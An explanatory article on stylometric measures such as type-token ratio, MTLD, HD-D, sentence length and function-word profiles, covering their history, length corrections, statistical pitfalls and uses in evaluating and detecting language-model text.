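# Stylometric features as evaluation signals: what type-token ratio, sentence length and function words can and cannot say about intent and character

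## What are stylometric features, and what are they used to judge?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. Stylometric features are countable properties of how a text is written, as opposed to its content. Scholars first used these features to work out who wrote disputed books. Later, teachers and testing companies used them to grade essays, and psychologists used them to study personality and lying. Researchers now apply them to the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

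Three kinds of stylometric feature are common. Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. Its simplest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR), which is the number of distinct words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Sentence length is the number of words in a sentence, usually averaged over the text. A function-word profile lists the rate at which a text uses each grammatical word, such as "the", "of", "I" or "but". It excludes content words, such as nouns, adjectives and most verbs.

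### A worked example

Take this text: "The dog saw the cat. The cat did not see the dog, and it ran."

The first sentence has 5 tokens and the second has 10, for a total of 15. There are 10 types: the, dog, saw, cat, did, not, see, and, it, ran. The TTR is therefore 10/15, or 0.67, and the mean sentence length is 15/2, or 7.5 words. Eight tokens, or 53%, are function words ("the" four times, and "did", "not", "and" and "it" once each). In the profile, "the" is 27% and each of the other four is 7%.

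These figures depend on how the words are counted. Treating "saw" and "see" as forms of one word lowers the TTR to 0.60, while counting "The" and "the" as two types gives 0.73. Leaving "did" and "not" off the list of function words reduces the function-word share to 40%. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, uses a list of 161 function words; a different list would give different percentages for the same papers. The TTR also tends to fall as a text grows, which is why the first sentence alone has a higher TTR of 0.80.

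### Why evaluators like them

Stylometric features take almost no computing time to measure. Even in 2007, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that psychologists use) could process a single-spaced page in a fraction of a second, according to its manual.

Anyone can also repeat a stylometric count. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares language models on 24 features of style. A program finds each feature by matching exact strings or fixed patterns, so the same text always yields the same numbers. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) relies on hand-made lists of words such as function words and hedges, and its released code includes the complete lists, so other researchers can run or dispute them.

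And a reader can inspect the result. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, separate human from machine text with 14 features, among them lexical diversity and mean sentence length. Their classifier is a single line of algebra:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{14} \beta_i x_i\right)$$

The program puts the features on a common scale, multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$, and adds up the products. The logistic function $\sigma$ then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Readers can look at the weights to see why a text scored high, while many neural detectors offer nothing as easy to interpret.

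### From disputed books to language models

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested that the average length of an author's words might identify the author. The physicist T. C. Mendenhall took up the idea in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887). He counted the letters in every word, a thousand words at a time, and plotted how many words there were of each length. The first thousand words of *Oliver Twist* included 38 one-letter words, 170 two-letter words and 235 three-letter words. He hoped the curve would identify a writer as a spectrum identifies hydrogen. He preferred it to a plain average because it could show differences that the average missed. Two consecutive thousand-word stretches of *Vanity Fair* contained 4,507 and 4,508 letters, so their averages were almost the same, but their curves visibly differed.

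Mendenhall's case for the method could still be made today. Counting is mechanical, so it keeps out an investigator's personal bias and lets others compare results directly. It may also expose habits that writers do not hide because they are unaware of them. Some of his results were encouraging. Two speeches that Edward Atkinson gave on the same subject, one to workingmen and one to alumni of a theological seminary, produced similar word-length curves despite plain differences in style. John Stuart Mill's curve peaked at two letters, while the novelists' peaked at three. Mendenhall attributed this to Mill's liberal use of prepositions, a function-word effect that he had picked up by accident while counting word lengths.

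He should have worried more that ten thousand words of Dickens and ten thousand of Thackeray produced surprisingly similar curves. He guessed that it would take a hundred thousand words to establish a writer's curve, and he granted that matching curves would be weaker evidence than different ones, since two writers might happen to share a curve. He also stated his assumptions (a stable personal vocabulary and steady habits of sentence-building) and asked for someone to test them.

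The statistician G. Udny Yule found sentences harder to count than he had expected. In older books a full stop often ends something that is not a grammatical sentence, and the printer may have put it there. In *On Sentence-Length as a Statistical Characteristic of Style in Prose*, Yule (1939) used his own judgement in such cases and admitted that his decisions were not always consistent. Software can apply a fixed rule, and *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* ends a sentence wherever it finds closing punctuation. Yule still found similar averages in different samples by the same author. Two samples of Bacon's essays averaged 48.4 and 48.5 words a sentence, and two of Macaulay's averaged 22.8 and 21.4. He concluded that sentence length is characteristic of an author, provided that the author is treating similar material in a similar way, since argument may well use longer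 sentences than description.

Yule then used sentence length to argue that Jean Gerson was unlikely to have written *De Imitatione Christi*. *On a distribution representing sentence-length in written prose* later supported this conclusion with a different statistical model. Yule's 1944 book on vocabulary introduced Yule's K, a measure stylometrists still use, which is higher when a text repeats a few words more heavily.

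In the 1960s, computers took over the tedious work, and researchers began to combine many features instead of searching for a single one. The most famous example is Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 study of the disputed *Federalist Papers*. Some computer results were unsound. A. Q. Morton, a clergyman, concluded from a computer analysis that six people had written the fourteen New Testament epistles traditionally attributed to Paul. When others applied his method to James Joyce, it attributed *Ulysses* to five authors.

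Earlier researchers had tried to identify who wrote a text. The psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues built LIWC to find out what the writer was like.

LIWC holds lists of words, called dictionaries, and reports the percentage of a text's words that fall in each. According to Chung and Pennebaker, groups of judges made the original lists by rating how closely some 2,000 words and word stems belonged to several dozen categories. The current version has over 100 dictionaries. Some are grammatical, such as articles, and others are meant to capture psychology, such as "cognitive processes", which has over 1,000 entries. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words scores 5.0% and 1.0%. A word can count in several dictionaries, so "celebrate" belongs to both positive emotion and achievement. The program doesn't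 take context into account, so "mad" counts as anger even in "he's mad for her", and its makers call it "a relatively crude instrument". They say such errors matter little over many words, and advise some scepticism about texts of fewer than 25 to 50 words. Longer texts do reduce the effect of scattered errors, but when a whole genre uses a word in another sense, more text only makes the wrong score steadier. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, repeat a warning that "crude" may be negative in a student essay and neutral in an energy report about crude oil.

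Schwartz and colleagues went beyond fixed word lists. They analysed the Facebook messages of about 75,000 volunteers who had also taken personality tests, to find which words, phrases and topics went with which trait. This method could find connections that nobody had thought to include in a list.

Researchers now also apply these older counts to text that language models write or revise. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) computes TTR for the answers in Compar:IA, a French service where people compare the answers of different models and vote, alongside the number of headers, bold phrases and emoji. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examines how personal narratives change when a model revises them, using measures that include Yule's K and Mendenhall's mean word length.

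### Four inferences from one number

These uses differ in how much they infer from the text. If a text averages 7.5 words a sentence, a reader might conclude that its sentences are short (a description), that a particular person or program wrote it (a source), that its writer is blunt (a trait), or that the writer was trying to mislead (an intent). Each conclusion goes further beyond the text than the one before, and each needs its own evidence.

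A description needs only a sound counting rule, but even a description can claim too much. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* counts hedges such as "perhaps" without separating a paper's own wording from the passages it quotes. The count measures how many hedging words a paper contains, which does not by itself show that its authors were being cautious.

To test methods for inferring a text's source, an investigator needs ground truth, meaning texts whose origin is already known. This is often easy to get. For example, researchers who prompt a model know which texts it produced.

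To check whether a feature indicates a trait, researchers need to know who wrote the text and also have a measure of the trait that does not depend on the writing, such as the personality tests that the Facebook volunteers took. Those tests are imperfect, so a feature can correlate with questionnaire scores and still fail to measure the trait.

Intent is even harder to judge because it can change from one text to the next. The same person, with the same habits, may write an honest letter and a fraudulent one on the same day. An investigator therefore needs to know what the writer was trying to do in each text, as when an experimenter has told half the writers to lie.

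It is easy to mistake evidence about register, the variety of language that suits a situation, for evidence about honesty. If all the honest texts in a collection were newspaper articles and all the dishonest ones were chat messages, a classifier could sort them perfectly by sentence length, having learned only to tell newspapers from chat. Its score would provide no evidence about honesty.

The reverse inference, from no difference in the features to no difference in the writers, is no safer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with access to a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges then compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. The study found no difference between the two groups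 in lexical diversity, sentence structure or pronoun use, and Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something the features do not capture. That may be right, but 41 texts are too few to exclude a modest difference in the features, and the significance test treated all 1,999 comparisons as independent although they reused the same few texts. The evidence for the judges' small preference is therefore weaker than its p-value of 0.000243 suggests.

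### The vocabulary of evidence

Studies of style report their results in a few statistical terms. In the table below, a construct is the unobserved quality a measure is meant to capture, such as honesty or extraversion. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure | Sentence length as a stand-in for careful thought |
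| Reliability | The degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result | Two runs of a program both return 7.5 words a sentence |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a measure captures the construct that its users say it captures | People known on other grounds to be honest score higher on an "honesty index", and topic or register does not explain why |
| Correlation, r | How closely two quantities follow a straight line together, from −1 to +1, with 0 for no linear relation | At r = 0.2, the rate of "I" accounts for 4% of the variance in an anxiety score (0.2 squared) |
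| Standardized difference, d or g | The gap between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation; g corrects d for small samples | Means of 16 and 14 words with a standard deviation of 4 give d = 0.5 |
| Accuracy | The share of cases that a classifier gets right | 90 correct labels on 100 texts is 90% |
| AUC | The probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance | Machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4, human texts 0.6 and 0.2; the machine text scores higher in three of four pairings, so AUC = 0.75 |

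Stylometric features are very reliable in the narrow sense used in the table, which can make them seem more trustworthy than they are. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, point to a tension between reliability and validity in automated text analysis, because a program that scores a text the same way every time may still miss what the language is doing. A more demanding kind of reliability requires a second text by the same writer to score like the first. Even perfect software does not guarantee that, especially for short texts.

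Accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of cases. If 95 texts in 100 are human, a detector that labels every text human is 95% accurate even though it can't tell the classes apart. Shan and colleagues avoid this by testing on equal numbers from each class, where guessing gets 50%. AUC does not depend on the mix, and it converts roughly into a standardized difference, d. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, AUC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56, a d of 0.5 to 0.64 and a d of 2 to 0.92.

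In Shan and colleagues' data, machine texts average two standard deviations above human texts in lexical diversity, a gap wide enough to classify many individual texts as human or machine. A large sample can also establish beyond reasonable doubt that a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is real, but using that difference to judge a single writer would be little better than chance.

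## What does the type-token ratio measure, and do its corrections work?

The TTR falls as a text grows because writers reuse words. In the opening sentence of a story, almost every word is new. A few pages later, "the", "of" and "and" have appeared, along with the characters' names and most of the subject's vocabulary. Every further word still adds to the number of tokens, but new types appear less and less often.

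Heaps' law, a regularity that linguists observe in large bodies of text, describes the slowdown. For a text with $N$ tokens and $V$ types,

$$V = K N^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{TTR} = \frac{V}{N} = K N^{\beta-1}$$

Researchers estimate the constants $K$ and $\beta$ from the text. Because $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, the exponent $\beta - 1$ is negative, so the TTR falls as the text gets longer. If $K = 3$ and $\beta = 0.7$, for example, the TTR is about 0.75 at 100 tokens, 0.38 at 1,000 and 0.19 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in length cuts it by about half, even though the writer's habits stay the same.

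A difference in text length can easily outweigh a real difference between writers. Suppose a second writer's vocabulary grows faster, with $\beta = 0.75$. In 1,000 tokens this writer uses about 533 types, against 378 for the first writer, and has a TTR of 0.53. Comparing that figure with the 0.75 from the first writer's 100-token text would wrongly suggest that the first writer has the more varied vocabulary.

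Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, checked Heaps' law on six collections of more than a billion words each and found values of $\beta$ between 0.53 and 0.61. Their English books contain 2.62 billion tokens and 3.1 million types, for a TTR of 0.0012. Their English tweets have a TTR of 0.0016 but contain only 1.8 billion tokens. Using the law to adjust the books' TTR to that size removes about half of the gap. Some researchers treat the growth rate as a measure in its own right, and *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) includes $\beta$ among its measures of diversity.

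The TTR also doesn't measure how evenly a writer uses words. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues imagine a language with only two words. Any ten-word text that contains both has a TTR of 0.2, whether each word appears five times or one appears nine times. Shannon entropy, which accounts for word frequencies, is 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

According to *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language*, the TTR is unrelated to age in children between 2 and 6, and children with expressive language disorder have more diverse vocabulary by this measure than typically developing children. This is likely because children who say less get a higher ratio.

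### Formulas that rescale the counts

The oldest corrections keep $V$ and $N$ but combine them differently. Root TTR, or Guiraud's index, divides by the square root of the length:

$$\text{Root TTR} = \frac{V}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Under Heaps' law this equals $K N^{\beta - 0.5}$, which stays constant only if $\beta$ is 0.5. With the illustrative values above, root TTR rises from 7.5 at 100 tokens to 11.9 at 1,000 and 18.9 at 10,000, so longer texts now look richer. Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices* that studies have repeatedly found this overcorrection in practice. They suspect that root TTR is still used in research on second-language learning partly because it correlates well with proficiency. But better learners also write more, so any measure that rewards length would correlate with proficiency.

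The Maas index uses logarithms:

$$a^2 = \frac{\log N - \log V}{(\log N)^2}$$

Unlike most measures, it gives a lower score to a more varied text, as *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) points out. With the same illustrative values and base-10 logarithms, it is 0.031 at 100 tokens, 0.047 at 1,000 and 0.045 at 10,000. The score is fairly steady for long texts, but short texts still come out as more varied.

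Yule's K looks at repetition instead of counting types. If $f_i$ is the number of times word $i$ appears, then

$$K_{\text{Yule}} = 10^4 \cdot \frac{\sum_i f_i^2 - N}{N^2}$$

Yule's K is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two tokens picked at random from a text are the same word. (This K is unrelated to the constant in Heaps' law.) For the 15-word text about the dog and the cat in the previous section, it is 711. When a text is shuffled and only part of it is counted, that chance stays about the same on average, which makes Yule's K steadier than a ratio of types to tokens. But very common words dominate the score, so a writer could double the number of rare words in a long text and barely change it.

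### Measures that hold the length fixed

A more direct solution is to measure every text at the same length. The moving-average TTR (MATTR) slides a window along the text one token at a time, computes the TTR inside each window, and averages the results. For a window of $n$ tokens, usually 50, with $V_j$ types in window $j$,

$$\mathrm{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-n+1} \sum_{j=1}^{N-n+1} \frac{V_j}{n}$$

MATTR is a local measure because it counts only the repetitions within a single window. If an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction, MATTR does not count that repetition.

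HD-D takes a global view. It answers a hypothetical question: if someone drew 42 tokens at random from the text, without putting any back, what would the TTR of the sample be on average? No sampling is necessary, because the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact answer:

$$\text{HD-D} = \frac{1}{42} \sum_{i=1}^{V} \left[ 1 - \binom{N-f_i}{42} \Big/ \binom{N}{42} \right]$$

The bracket is the probability that word $i$ appears at least once in the sample. In a 300-token text, this probability is 0.14 for a word that occurs once and about 0.96 for a word that occurs 20 times. Adding a second copy of a word that had appeared only once raises its probability to about 0.26, so repeating a word can raise the diversity score.

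The older vocd-D does much the same thing by trial. The program draws many random samples of 35 to 50 tokens, plots their average TTR against sample size $n$, and looks for the value of $D$ that brings this curve closest to the plotted points:

$$\mathrm{TTR}(n) = \frac{D}{n}\left[\left(1 + \frac{2n}{D}\right)^{1/2} - 1\right]$$

Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis showed in 2007 that vocd-D in effect approximates HD-D, and the two usually correlate well above 0.90. HD-D is exact and gives the same result every time, so there is little reason to prefer vocd-D.

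### MTLD, step by step

The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) sets a TTR threshold of 0.72 and measures how many words a text runs, on average, before its TTR drops below that threshold. McCarthy and Jarvis compared MTLD with the main alternatives in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010).

Given the string "the cat saw the cat and the dog saw the bird", the program reads from the left and updates the TTR after every word. When the TTR falls below 0.72, it counts one "factor" and restarts the calculation from the next word.

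| Word | Types / tokens since last restart | TTR |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| cat | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| saw | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| the | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| cat | 3/5 | 0.60 (first factor complete; restart) |
| and | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| the | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| dog | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| saw | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| the | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| bird | 5/6 | 0.83 (end of text) |

The last six words never reach the threshold, so the program gives them partial credit for the distance they have covered from 1.00 towards 0.72:

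$$\frac{1 - 0.833}{1 - 0.72} = 0.595$$

The forward pass therefore has 1.595 factors in 11 words, or 6.9 words per factor. Next the program reads the string from the right. The TTR falls below 0.72 only at the ninth word, and the two words left over ("cat" and "the") differ from each other, so they add no partial factor. The backward pass therefore has one factor in 11 words, or 11.0 words per factor. MTLD is the mean of the two passes, about 8.9.

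The example omits the usual rule that no factor can end before its tenth word, but it shows why MTLD is unreliable on short texts. The same 11 words score 6.9 in one direction and 11.0 in the other because of where the breaks fall and how the unfinished factor is estimated. In a text of several thousand words, one unfinished factor hardly matters.

### How much length dependence remains?

To test a correction, researchers need texts that differ in length but are otherwise as similar as possible. The most common method cuts each text into halves, thirds and quarters and compares the average score of the pieces with the score of the whole. In a 1998 study, Fiona Tweedie and Harald Baayen instead shuffled the words of a text and measured longer and longer stretches of the shuffled version.

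Bestgen (2023), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, applied both methods and two variants to 188 essays by Asian learners of English, shortened to 240 tokens each, and 223 essays by European learners, shortened to 400. He also used a different statistic from many earlier studies, which had checked only whether the average score differed significantly between lengths. In his own data, that check was badly misleading. When he cut the Asian learners' essays into pieces, the average MATTR hardly moved (0.774 to 0.775, p = 0.67), but many individual essays changed places in the ranking. When he shuffled the words, individual scores were almost constant, but a difference of 0.0001 in the average was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

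Bestgen therefore used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between texts. A value of 1 means length makes no difference. TTR, root TTR, Maas and a similar logarithmic index did extremely poorly. MATTR and MTLD were almost always above 0.90, with MATTR slightly ahead. HD-D reached at least 0.9993 in every test except the one that cuts texts into pieces.

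HD-D was almost bound to get a near-perfect result, because the other three tests all delete words at random and HD-D is itself an average over random samples. Real texts don't grow by adding words at random, since a writer who continues either moves to a new point or starts repeating things.

HD-D does less well in studies that cut texts into pieces. Fred Zenker and Kristopher Kyle divided 4,542 learner essays into sections of 50 to 200 words and compared nine measures. MATTR was the most stable across lengths, while TTR, root TTR and log TTR were the least stable. Kyle, Sung and colleagues later found that D, the family that includes HD-D, was not reliable across lengths in learners' spoken answers, whereas tuned versions of MATTR and MTLD were. Bestgen replies that cutting is unfair to a global measure, because a short piece cannot contain the long-distance repetitions of the whole text.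 He is right about the mathematics, but someone comparing a 100-word reply with a 400-word reply has the same problem, since the short reply is not a random sample of a longer one. If the same reply scores as more varied on both HD-D and MATTR, that is better evidence than either score alone.

Fixing the sample size also creates a new problem, because the size chosen can change which text looks more varied. Suppose text A has 20 words used five times each, and text B, also 100 tokens long, has one word used 41 times and 59 others used once each. Two tokens picked at random are different words with probability 0.96 in A and 0.83 in B, so A looks more varied. But in a random sample of 42 tokens, B looks more varied, with about 26 different words to A's 19. The ranking reverses because small samples mostly reflect the common words, and rare words gain weight as the sample grows.

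Bestgen found such reversals in real essays for every measure he tested, though their practical effect was small. In the Asian learners' essays, the correlation between HD-D and quality ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34 as he changed the sample size. He suggests trying several sizes, or keeping the size at 42 so that others can compare results.

MATTR also gives words in the middle of a text far more weight than words at the ends. In a 240-token text with a 50-token window, the first word falls in one window and a word in the middle falls in fifty. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, considers the measure excellent for tracking variety through a long text but questionable as a score for the whole text.

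### How short can a text be?

In their usual forms, HD-D needs at least 42 tokens and MATTR at least 50, because a shorter text cannot fill HD-D's sample or MATTR's window. MTLD needs about 100. When Rie Koizumi and Yo In'nami tested samples of 50 to 200 words from 38 learners' spoken answers, length affected every measure to some extent, but MTLD became stable at 100 words.

Many ordinary texts are shorter than that. Kurdi (2020), in *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information*, collected 6,171 graded reading texts for learners of English. The easiest level averaged 113 words with a standard deviation of 105, so many of its texts must have been under 100 words. The hardest level averaged 191 words. With the illustrative Heaps values, that difference in length alone would lower the TTR from 0.73 to 0.62 and make the harder texts look less varied.

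For short texts, the simplest remedy is to compare sections of equal length. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) discusses a proposal to count the types in a fixed-length section from the middle of each text. This removes the length effect completely, but it ignores the rest of the text, and a different section might give a different result.

### What else moves the scores?

Even when text length is controlled, a diversity score reflects much more than the writer, including the writing task. One study of learner writing that Kyle, Sung and colleagues review found clear differences in MTLD between narrative, descriptive and professional tasks, and between prompts of the same type. Zenker and Kyle found small but meaningful differences between two argumentative prompts. Another researcher, who used the same collection of essays but measured D, found negligible differences.

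Register also affects measures of lexical diversity. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that word entropy rises as language becomes less formal, which they attribute to slang, abbreviations and freer expression. Their program treats anything between spaces or punctuation marks as a word, so a misspelling also counts as a new type and can raise measured diversity even when the writer's vocabulary is no larger. The tokens that language models process are often pieces of words, and a TTR computed on those pieces is not comparable with one computed on whole words.

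The definition of a type matters especially in languages with many word endings. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues' Turkish tweets contain 13.3 million types and their English tweets 2.8 million, in collections of the same size. The Turkish count is higher because Turkish builds long words out of many parts, and the program counts each combination separately. Lemmatization, which groups the forms of a word under one dictionary entry, reduces this effect. The definition makes some difference even in English. *How operationalizations of word types affect measures of lexical diversity* (2021) compared several definitions against the judgements of 55 raters and got mixed results for two of them.

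Diversity carries some information about the person. In a study of learners' speech, proficiency correlated with HD-D at 0.62 and with MTLD at 0.54. The correlation with root TTR was higher, at 0.70, probably because root TTR also rises when people talk more. Illness can lower diversity. Kurdi (2023), in *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples*, describes studies that traced a decline in the late novels of Iris Murdoch, who had Alzheimer's disease, and compared her with P. D. James, who aged healthily. Kurdi's program distinguished patients from healthy people with over 91% accuracy, but it drew on a pool of 99 vocabulary features, and diversity measures were only one group of them. Everyone in that experiment also described the same picture. Without such control over the task, a low score could result from illness, a narrow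 subject, use of a foreign language or deliberate repetition.

### Do the scores match what readers notice?

Researchers have also asked people to rate texts for diversity or quality. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and the formulas' scores. The ranges in the last two rows show how Bestgen's results changed with the sample size or threshold.

| What people rated | Texts | HD-D | MATTR | MTLD |
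|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (Jarvis, 2017) | 60 written retellings of a story | 0.67 | 0.58 | not given |
| Diversity (Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis, 2021) | 615 argumentative essays | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Quality (Bestgen) | 188 essays by Asian learners | 0.29–0.34 | 0.34–0.39 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Quality (Bestgen) | 223 essays by European learners | 0.48–0.52 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.44–0.46 |

A correlation of 0.60 is respectable, but it leaves 64% of the variation in people's ratings of diversity unexplained. *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements* (2021) also found that the best predictor of the ratings was abundance, the number of different words in an essay. Abundance and variety together accounted for 74% of the variation.

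This is a problem for correcting for length. A longer essay usually contains more different words, and readers seem to give it credit for them. The corrected measures deliberately remove that advantage, so they are suited to measuring how densely a writer varies vocabulary but not to predicting which text readers will find rich. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) avoids relying on a single score by measuring six dimensions separately, including text length, the number of unique words and how evenly they are used.

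The correlation with quality is weaker, at 0.24 to 0.52 in the essays Bestgen studied. An evaluator who used MTLD to grade a single essay would often be wrong.

### Variety within a text and across many texts

All the measures so far describe one text at a time. People who evaluate language models often want to know something else, namely whether a model gives different answers on different occasions. They use other measures for this:

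- Distinct-n pools all the outputs and divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. Distinct-1 is simply the TTR of the pool.
- Self-BLEU scores each output by how many word sequences it shares with the others, and then averages. A high score means that the outputs resemble each other.
- The compression ratio divides the size of the combined file by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so again a high ratio means less variety.

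Variety within each text can rise while variety across texts falls. Suppose a developer retrains a model and collects three short replies before and after:

| | Replies | TTR of each reply | Distinct-1 of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | "Yes, yes, go." / "No, no, wait." / "Well, well, maybe." | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After | "Thanks for asking." / "Thanks for asking." / "Thanks for asking." | 1.00 | 0.33 |

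The retrained model has a more varied vocabulary as measured by TTR, but it produces the same response every time. Distinct-n is no more reliable than TTR when lengths differ, because it falls as the pool of text grows. A fair comparison needs the same number of outputs from each model, at similar lengths.

### A careful use: PSI-Bench

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used MTLD to evaluate chatbots that play patients with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise on them. It compared 14 simulators, built from seven language models in two simulation frameworks, with the patients' side of human conversations about depression. Lexical diversity was one of five things it measured.

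Hoang and colleagues' choice of MTLD mattered because the simulators wrote much more than the human patients. The humans averaged 18 words a message and the wordiest simulator averaged 319, which over sixteen messages makes about 290 words against 5,100. On the illustrative Heaps values, the TTR would be 0.55 for the human and 0.23 for the simulator even if both varied their words in the same way, so an evaluator who relied on TTR might have concluded that the simulator's vocabulary was poorer. By MTLD, that simulator's vocabulary was more varied, with a score of 118 against a human average of 66. Hoang and colleagues also left out conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens.

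They then compared whole distributions as well as averages. One simulator had a mean MTLD of 66.5, almost identical to the human mean of 66.3, but its standard deviation was 6.9, compared with 23.8 for the humans. Real people ranged from very repetitive to very varied, while the simulated patients clustered near the average. Comparing only averages would have missed this difference. All 14 simulators had a much narrower spread than the humans, and 12 also had clearly higher averages.

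Some of that gap may come from the human data. The 1,398 reference conversations combine 923 typed chats between crowdworkers with 475 transcripts of counselling sessions. Typed and spoken language differ in register, which could widen the human spread regardless of how varied the patients are.

Hoang and colleagues also joined all the human patients' messages into one long text. Its MTLD was 57.5, well below the average of 66.3 for single conversations, while the simulators' scores hardly changed. They suggest cautiously that human patients may share some vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that joining texts with different MTLDs produces a score below their average. Two 1,000-word conversations with MTLDs of 40 and 100 average 70, but they contain 25 and 10 factors, so the joined text has 35 factors in 2,000 words and an MTLD of 57, even if the two speakers have no words in common. The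 drop is larger when the scores differ more, and for the human mean and spread the joined score should be roughly 58. MTLD also starts afresh every 60 words or so, so it almost never compares one patient's words with another's. Distinct-n or self-BLEU would have been a better test of shared vocabulary.

To check the benchmark as a whole, Hoang and colleagues asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated conversations was more realistic. The majority agreed with the benchmark's ranking in 92% of pairs. The pairs were at least four ranks apart and the ranking combined all five measures, so this supports the overall score more than MTLD alone. But the professionals' comments fit the MTLD result, because they described the less realistic patients as too polished and noted their sophisticated vocabulary.

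## What do sentence length and function-word profiles capture?

Unlike the TTR, average sentence length does not fall as a text grows, so it needs no correction for text length. The difficulty is deciding where a sentence ends, as Yule found.

### Where does a sentence end?

The text "Dr. Lee packed three things: a map; a torch; and a rope. She left at 6 a.m. on Monday." has 19 words. A human reader counts two sentences, with a mean of 9.5 words. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space also splits the text after "Dr." and "a.m.", so it counts four sentences, with a mean of 4.75. If the program also splits at colons and semicolons, it counts seven, with a mean of 2.7.

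Lists can cause the opposite error. Shan and colleagues count sentences with sent_tokenize, a ready-made function that recognises common abbreviations but still relies on closing punctuation. If bullet points have no full stops, the function runs the list into the next sentence. When a chatbot uses more bullet points than a person does, a difference in their measured sentence length may therefore partly reflect layout.

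Human judgement isn't a reliable remedy. Holmes and Tweedie (1995), in *Forensic Stylometry*, describe two analysts who used the same sentence-based method on the same text but left out different sentences. One dropped a sentence that his colleague kept. He considered it a list, although he kept others with a similar structure.

Splitting errors also carry over into readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is to read. One of Shan and colleagues' features combines average sentence length with the share of long words. In its usual form, known as the Gunning fog index, it is

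$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \left( \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100 \cdot \frac{\text{words of three or more syllables}}{\text{words}} \right)$$

The Gunning fog index is meant to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. A 300-word passage with 15 sentences and 30 long words averages 20 words per sentence, and 10% of its words are long, so it scores 0.4 × (20 + 10) = 12. If an editor cuts every sentence in two without changing a word, the score falls to 8, although the ideas are no easier. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses six readability formulas alongside average sentence length. All six depend on a count of sentences, so a bad rule for splitting text into sentences distorts all seven features.

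### The spread, and the trouble with "burstiness"

Mean sentence length does not show how much sentences vary within a text. Four sentences of 15 words each have the same mean as sentences of 4, 26, 5 and 25 words, but the standard deviations are 0 and 10.5. Researchers often divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, here 0 and 0.70, so that they can compare variation between writers whose average sentence lengths differ.

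Some papers call this quantity "burstiness". *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) computes burstiness as the coefficient of variation of sentence lengths, and mentions that the word often refers instead to the uneven distribution of a particular word. Shan and colleagues use the same name for the coefficient of variation of word frequencies, which is high when a few words account for much of a text. The two measures can disagree completely, as these nine-word texts show:

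| Text | Variation in sentence length | Variation in word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog ran. The cat sat. The bird sang." | 0 | 0.54 |
| "Stop. Nobody heard anything except distant rain falling outside." | 0.78 | 0 |

Burstiness computed from word frequencies also depends on text length. As a text grows, the count of "the" keeps rising while new words enter with a count of one. With the Heaps values from the previous section and a Yule's K of 100, this burstiness rises from about 1.8 at 1,000 tokens to 4.3 at 10,000. Variation in sentence length does not inherently change with text length.

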